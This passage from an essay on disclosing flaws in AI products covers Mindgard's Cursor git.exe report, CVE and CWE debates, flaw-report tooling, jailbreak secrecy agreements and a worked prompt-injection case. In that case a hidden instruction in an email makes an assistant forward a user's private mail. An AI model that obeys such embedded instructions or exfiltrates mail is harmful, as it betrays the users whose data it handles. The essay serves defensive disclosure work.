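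### Mindgard's publication of a Cursor flaw

In July 2026, the AI security firm Mindgard published a flaw in Cursor, the coding assistant, after waiting 211 days. Programmers use a tool called Git to track changes to their code. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, when someone opens a project on Windows, Cursor looks for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker has put a malicious program named git.exe there, Cursor runs it without asking. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which kept opening new windows while the project was open.

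The Cursor vulnerability is an ordinary, patchable bug, not a design flaw. Cursor could stop running programs from the project folder without taking away anything users want, and the attack doesn't involve the language model. The case is still relevant to delay, because users are equally unprotected whether a vendor can't fix a problem or could but doesn't.

Mindgard found the bug on 15 December 2025 and reported it the same day. After several of Mindgard's messages went unanswered, Cursor's head of security explained that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard to use the company's private bounty programme. HackerOne, which handled the reports, closed Mindgard's as out of scope, reopened it after Mindgard objected, and confirmed that the attack worked. Mindgard says that its later requests for updates went unanswered and that Cursor released dozens of new versions that still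 had the bug. This account comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI products.

If it is accurate, the delay closely matches the first case in the harm comparison, in which the vendor does nothing. Waiting changed the total harm by (h0 − h2) × 211. Planting a program with a familiar name is an old trick that many attackers would think to try, so h0 was probably not negligible. To protect users, Mindgard advised companies to block programs of that name from running in project folders, and individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Users could have taken these precautions in December.

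Mindgard had no way to know in December that Cursor would do nothing. A vendor that can fix a bug in a week deserves the chance, and the reply from Cursor's head of security gave some reason to expect a fix. The expected benefit of waiting fell with each unanswered message and was small by the spring.

Mindgard also couldn't have withheld the method the way Anthropic and OpenAI did. To block the attack, an administrator has to know which file name to block and in which folders, and anyone who knows that can carry out the attack.

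## How reports of architectural flaws in AI products can be handled

Cursor could have fixed the flaw Mindgard reported by changing where its program looks for Git. A design flaw may have no such fix, so a researcher who reports one needs another way to decide whom to tell, what to ask for and when to publish. Several proposals since 2020 would help, although few deal directly with flaws that nobody can repair.

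### Giving machine-learning flaws CVE identifiers

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their test case was VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on adversarial examples, which has no CVE identifier. They followed it through six stages of vulnerability management: discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

Discovery would hardly change, because academics were already finding these flaws and had published more than 1,900 papers on them since 2014. Problems begin at intake, when the recipient scores the flaw's severity. CVSS, the usual scoring system, runs from 0 to 10 and is based on the reasonable worst case. Gradient descent, the training method behind the flaw, could be part of almost any product, so the worst case might be an attack that crashes a self-driving car over a network, without a login or any action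 by the user. That attack scores 10.0, the maximum, even if no confidential data is lost. A photo-sorting app would get the same score as the car, so nobody could use the score to decide which to deal with first. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault.

During analysis, a security team has to find out whether it runs the affected software, which is hard when vendors don't reveal their algorithms. This secrecy also makes coordination harder. At the disclosure stage, security teams expect advance notice, but machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues thought a conflict between the two groups was almost certain but declined to predict how it would end.

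All these problems make it harder to respond to a flaw. Scanners might never match a flaw's identifier to a deployed system, in which case the identifier would change nothing. Or owners might learn exactly which of their systems are vulnerable but have no fix to install. In a better case, owners would discover that they had taken on more risk than they realised and reconsider whether they need the system or how they protect it, which would be useful even without a fix.

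By the CVE rules of the time, the note seemed to qualify for one CVE identifier. Many CERT/CC analysts disagreed and preferred to list the problem in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. For example, CWE has an entry for buffer overflows as a type, and an overflow in a particular product gets a CVE identifier. The analysts' practical reason was that many organisations set their staff a deadline for fixing every flaw that has a CVE identifier, and nobody could have met such a deadline here. Also, no one owns gradient descent in the way that a standards body owns a protocol. Spring and colleagues left the disagreement unresolved.

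They then tried attaching identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used programs for detecting people in images. This allowed much more specific advice, such as requiring uniforms at a site or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But every model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so each would have had an open identifier from the day of its release, probably with a critical score. Researchers might also have stopped sharing their models to avoid the stigma.

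CVE-2019-8760 may already have been such an identifier. It covers a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple addressed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple owned the model, could retrain it and could send the new version to every phone. An identifier seems most useful when it refers to something that an owner can find and somebody can change. NVIDIA similarly argues that, for language models, the real vulnerabilities usually lie in the frameworks and applications around the model. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the thought experiment also supports it. Weaknesses of the models themselves could go into the CWE catalogue, which has an AI Working Group. Cisco, which helps lead the group, says its AI expertise helps define the scope of AI-related weaknesses.

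### Whether a flaw has to be unexpected

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a separate process for machine learning. They point out that people expect models to make mistakes. A vendor learns very little from a report that a spam filter missed one email, but a lot from a report of a repeatable way around the filter. A report therefore needs some standard to measure the behaviour against.

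One proposed standard for judging these reports is an extended model card, a public description of an AI system. The card's "intent" section explains what the system is for, with measurable promises where possible, such as a false alarm rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. Its "scope" section lists what the vendor doesn't promise. A researcher submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. If the vendor rejects the report, she can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show her.

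Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as behaviour that is unexpected and falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Read literally, this definition excludes flaws in the design itself. The scope section widens the gap, because its main purpose is to exclude known problems that the vendor has no intention or ability to resolve in the next year. One sample entry excludes prompt injection for a language model with no protections. A vendor could renew that exclusion every year, and the rules would then formally allow it to dismiss reports of the problem as "working as intended".

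A well-written card could avoid much of this. Suppose the vendor promises in the email assistant's card never to share a user's mail without consent. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant forward mail would break that promise, even though every component works as designed. Cattell and colleagues also want a card for the whole system, including the safeguards around the model, so an exclusion in the model's card need not apply to the assistant. But the vendor writes the card and can leave the promise out. The panel may recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem, but only under a procedure for popular uses that the card did not anticipate. The researcher would struggle to use that procedure, because reading mail is an expected use of an email assistant.

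In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written for a trial at a hacker conference in 2024, Cattell explains that the paper leaves out the drawbacks of the proposed process mostly because the process was untested.

### Legal protection and a common report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre, called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a central hub to collect and share their findings. Cohen and Sherrets, who helped write the paper, summarise it in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. One flaw can affect several companies' AI systems, so a standard report would let a researcher inform all of them. The paper also warns that AI companies' terms of service often forbid practices such as reverse engineering, and that broad readings of those terms deter people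 from looking for flaws.

The usual protection is a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to pursue legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith. CISA and its partners offer sample wording. A safe harbour works less well when different companies own parts of the product. The maker of the email assistant can authorise tests of the assistant, but it can't waive the model supplier's terms. If a third party sues, CISA's sample wording commits the vendor to stating publicly that it authorised the research, which would help the researcher but not fully protect her.

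In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea of a standard report into software. They first compared 12 existing reporting schemes, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three schemes allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Some were security researchers, who tried early versions by reporting flaws they had actually found. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. The resulting form has six required fields and can expand to about 30, depending on earlier answers. It opens with three questions:

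- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form directs them to specialist authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The form uses the other two answers to classify the problem as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Later fields cover the affected system and version, the steps to reproduce the problem, the people it affects, and the reporter's plans to publish.

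The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If she names an affected model, the software suggests its developer as a recipient. She can also send the report to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if disclosure is warranted, coordinate it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

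FLARE-AI suits design flaws better than Cattell and colleagues' process does, because its definition of a flaw covers any conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, even if those conditions are expected. But the software only delivers reports, and the recipients decide what to do with them. It also gives little help with timing. A sample report in the paper records that the finder intends to publish within 30 days and where they will publish, but it has no field for what the date depends on.

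Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker responses. They also defer work on flaws that spread through an AI supply chain, such as the email assistant's, where one company's product relies on another company's model.

### Secrecy agreements and an independent clearinghouse

Even when a report reaches the right company, other affected companies may never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, blame this partly on secrecy agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first agree not to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even to problems the company has resolved. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore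 be unable to warn the competitor.

Researchers who refuse to sign a secrecy agreement have few other ways to report a flaw. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. Google prefers in-product feedback for such problems, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they found no way to describe a method of attack rather than a particular bad answer. CISA advises vendors to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook or undervalue them, and to avoid blanket secrecy agreements.

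Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit secrecy to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish a severity rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally let researchers appeal to such an expert. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks suggests some of this is practical. It requires no secrecy agreement, lets researchers publish at a time coordinated with the company, and allows them to tell other vendors.

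A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade jailbreaks on one scale, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish figures on how long developers took to fix each problem. Participating developers would fund the rewards, which might make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them.

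The plan assumes that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave defend this by pointing to methods that use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The assumption may hold for particular classes, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. An embargo that lasted until such a fix might be permanent. Their wording for secrecy agreements avoids this problem by letting researchers publish after either a fix or a set period. A clearinghouse could use the same rule for design flaws.

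### What counts as an adequate response

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* deals most directly with what a vendor can offer when it has no patch. The policy accepts input and output filters, better standing instructions for the model, and architectural changes to how a product retrieves data. Most of these are, strictly speaking, mitigations, but Mindgard judges them by their robustness, not their method. It may keep a case open if a simple change of wording can defeat the measure. When only retraining would solve the underlying problem, Mindgard considers this when deciding whether to allow more time, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime.

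This gives an embargo something to wait for other than a fix. However, the policy doesn't say how robust is robust enough. A researcher and a vendor could agree on a test in advance. Suppose they try n reworded attacks, chosen at random and independently, and all of them fail. They can then be 95 percent confident that the success rate for such attacks is below p if

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If a vendor responds to a report by adding a filter, the researcher can test it with randomly chosen rewordings of the attack. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of them succeed, the researcher needs 299 failed attacks in a row. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of rewording tried, and a real attacker doesn't choose at random. The test is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a filter than for certifying that it is strong. If the vendor instead uses ordinary code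 to require approval before the assistant sends mail, the researcher can check whether the assistant has any way to send mail without that approval.

Mindgard's timetable is less clear, because its policy contains both a 90-day deadline and a statement that Mindgard will publish details 30 days after its first report. Mindgard can grant extensions of up to 30 days at a time if the vendor is making progress. A vendor planning a change to its product would need to know which deadline applies.

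### Preparing the report on the email assistant

Suppose the researcher's hidden instruction made the email assistant forward a private message to an outside address without asking the user. Her test produced findings about the attack text, the assistant's permissions and the model. She can put them under separate headings in one report, so that the vendor can't close the whole report because one part is already known.

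She sends the report to the assistant's maker through its security contact, with a working demonstration and a record of how often the attack worked, for example 14 times out of 20. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people who disclose machine-learning flaws should make more effort to supply exploits, partly because published attacks often ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access.

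More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a company's product could follow Mindgard's practice of trying to contact the company at least three times, by different routes, over 30 days or more before considering bringing in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

### The attack text

The researcher should report the hidden line to both the product's maker, who can filter it, and the model's developer, who can train the model against it. If the same wording works on competing products, she should tell those vendors too, as CERT/CC did with two jailbreaks it reported to several companies in 2025. She can also ask each recipient to test reworded versions. CISA advises development teams to look for other examples of the same class of flaw.

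If a researcher's prompt is only a new version of a familiar technique, an embargo would protect very little. She can immediately publish a description of what happened, leaving out the exact wording. If the technique itself is new, a few weeks' notice gives the product's maker time to add a filter and the model's developer time to begin training the model against it. The parties should agree on a publication date at the start, since none of them can promise that the training will work. They should publish earlier if attackers start to use the technique.

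Under the CVE rules, a prompt that merely gets past an imperfect filter shouldn't receive its own identifier. It doesn't need its own advisory either, since a sentence about the technique in the product's advisory is enough.

### The assistant's permissions

The assistant's ability to forward mail without asking is the most important finding, because the maker can change it without anyone else's help. The researcher should ask for a control in ordinary code that either requires approval before mail goes to an unfamiliar address or prevents the assistant from sending anything while it reads a stranger's message. The control should be on by default, since CISA warns vendors not to assume that customers have followed advice on secure settings. CISA also suggests letting the researcher confirm that a change works.

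The reporter can publish when the maker releases the control or the agreed deadline arrives, whichever comes first. An approval step is a fairly small change, so a deadline near the lower end of the usual 45 to 90 days seems reasonable. A maker that needs longer could switch off automatic sending in the meantime, which fits Mindgard's condition for an extension.

If the maker replies that the behaviour is intended, the researcher has no mitigation to wait for. Customers can protect themselves by withdrawing the product's permission to send mail, and attackers already know about prompt injection in general, so publishing soon should do less harm than waiting. The researcher can give the maker a final date, perhaps a week away, to correct any errors or reconsider. She should still withhold the prompt, because customers don't need it to change the setting.

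The advisory can follow the list of contents in CISA's guide even without a patch. It might read:

> The assistant can send email without the user's approval while it is reading a message from someone else. An attacker who emails a user may be able to obtain that user's private messages. All current versions are affected, and no update is available. Administrators should turn off the assistant's permission to send mail. This prevents theft by email, but a hidden instruction may still make the assistant's summaries false or misleading.

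An ordinary advisory would lack the last sentence. It tells customers what risk remains after they follow all the recommendations, so they don't mistake the mitigation for a fix. The maker should keep this sentence when an approval step becomes available.

A CVE identifier suits this finding because the missing approval step is a weakness in a named product. Microsoft set a precedent by assigning one to EchoLeak, even though it repaired the flaw on its own servers. A scanner may have nothing to detect in a hosted assistant, but customers can cite the identifier when they ask the maker what it has done about the flaw.

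### The model's weakness

The researcher has also confirmed that the model can mistake data for instructions. This is already public knowledge, so she can discuss it without an embargo. She should still mention it in her report, since a maker that rents its model may not realise that better training alone won't solve the problem. If she has learned something new about the model, as Ye and colleagues did with fake reasoning, she can give the model's developer advance notice with a fixed deadline, as she would for a new attack technique.

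A researcher who reports an architectural flaw can ask the developer to document it, publish how often attacks succeed under stated conditions, and tell customers which permissions are dangerous to grant. She can't reasonably ask for a fix. CISA recommends that security staff formally tell senior management about recurring classes of vulnerability, with evidence that the company needs a plan to eliminate them. For an architectural flaw, the plan might consist of research and limits on what products built on the model may do.

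One general notice could cover the weakness in all language models, much as CERT/CC's note covers adversarial examples. Each product's advisory could refer to it, as Peterson suggested for industrial protocols. The notice should state plainly that no update is expected and include a date so readers can tell whether the advice is still current.

The CVE rules might permit one shared identifier, but it would have the problems with scoring, scanning and repair deadlines that Spring and colleagues described. A CWE entry would suit the weakness better, and the identifier for the assistant's missing approval step could refer to that entry as its cause.

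### The steps and what supports them

The table sets out the whole procedure. "Inference" marks steps that follow from the evidence but that no source recommends in this form.

| Layer | Question | Answer | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack text | Who is told? | The maker, the model's developer, and other vendors whose products it works on | CERT/CC's practice for other vendors; otherwise inference |
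| | What response? | Block it, test reworded versions, look for similar flaws | Mindgard on rewording; CISA on similar flaws |
| | What sets the date? | No embargo for a known technique; a fixed deadline for a new one | Inference |
| | What does the advisory say? | One sentence on the technique, without the prompt | Barton-Cooper and Gleave on withholding prompts; otherwise inference |
| | CVE identifier? | No | CVE rules |
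| Permissions | Who is told? | The maker privately, then customers through the advisory | Ordinary CVD practice |
| | What response? | An approval step in ordinary code, on by default | Thacker on approval; the default is inference |
| | What sets the date? | Release of the control or the deadline, whichever is first; about a week after a refusal | Ordinary CVD practice; the week is inference |
| | What does the advisory say? | Who is affected, which setting to change, what risk remains | CISA; the remaining risk is inference |
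| | CVE identifier? | Yes | CVE rules and the EchoLeak precedent |
| Model | Who is told? | The public, with advance notice to the developer only for new findings | CERT/CC's note on adversarial examples; otherwise inference |
| | What response? | Documentation, success rates for attacks, guidance for makers | Inference |
| | What sets the date? | Nothing, since the weakness is already public | Inference |
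| | What does the advisory say? | One general notice that product advisories refer to | Peterson's proposal and CERT/CC's practice |
| | CVE identifier? | Preferably a CWE entry | Many of CERT/CC's analysts, according to Spring and colleagues |

The advice on timing has the least support. Most published policies tie the embargo to a remedy, so when there is no remedy, the researcher has to base the timing on the likely harm. The one-week wait after a refusal could just as well be two weeks. It should give the maker time to check the advisory without becoming another embargo.

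### Where the three positions would object

Bargury would probably accept the private report about permissions, because his rule makes an exception for risky choices that a vendor made unknowingly. He would object to withholding the prompt, since he believes organisations need vivid examples before they take the risk seriously. A video of the assistant forwarding a private message would be vivid enough for most of them, even with the hidden text obscured. Once the approval step is in place, the prompt can do much less damage, so the researcher could publish it for other people to test their own products. Bargury's objection is stronger if the maker refuses to change anything, because customers would have to trust the researcher's account of an attack they couldn't reproduce, and the maker could more easily play it down.

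Vendors that regard the behaviour as intended would object most to the identifier and to publication soon after a refusal. Their case is reasonable if customers deliberately turned on automatic sending after a clear warning. The researcher's finding is then much closer to a documented limit, and she may have nothing to report beyond what the warning already says. Their case is weaker if automatic sending was on by default. Vendors could also argue that people tire of approval requests and click through them, but this supports asking for approval only when mail goes to an unfamiliar address, rather than having no control at all.

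Those who favour notice in every case would object to the lack of private notice about the model's weakness. OX Security found vendors that apparently didn't know what their products allowed, even though MCP's designers did. Small companies that build email assistants may be in the same position with prompt injection, and few of them will look for a general notice from CERT/CC. The researcher can't write to all of them. Only the model's developer has a complete list, because it bills them. On the day CERT/CC publishes the notice, the developer could send it to every company that rents the model, with instructions for checking which permissions their products grant.
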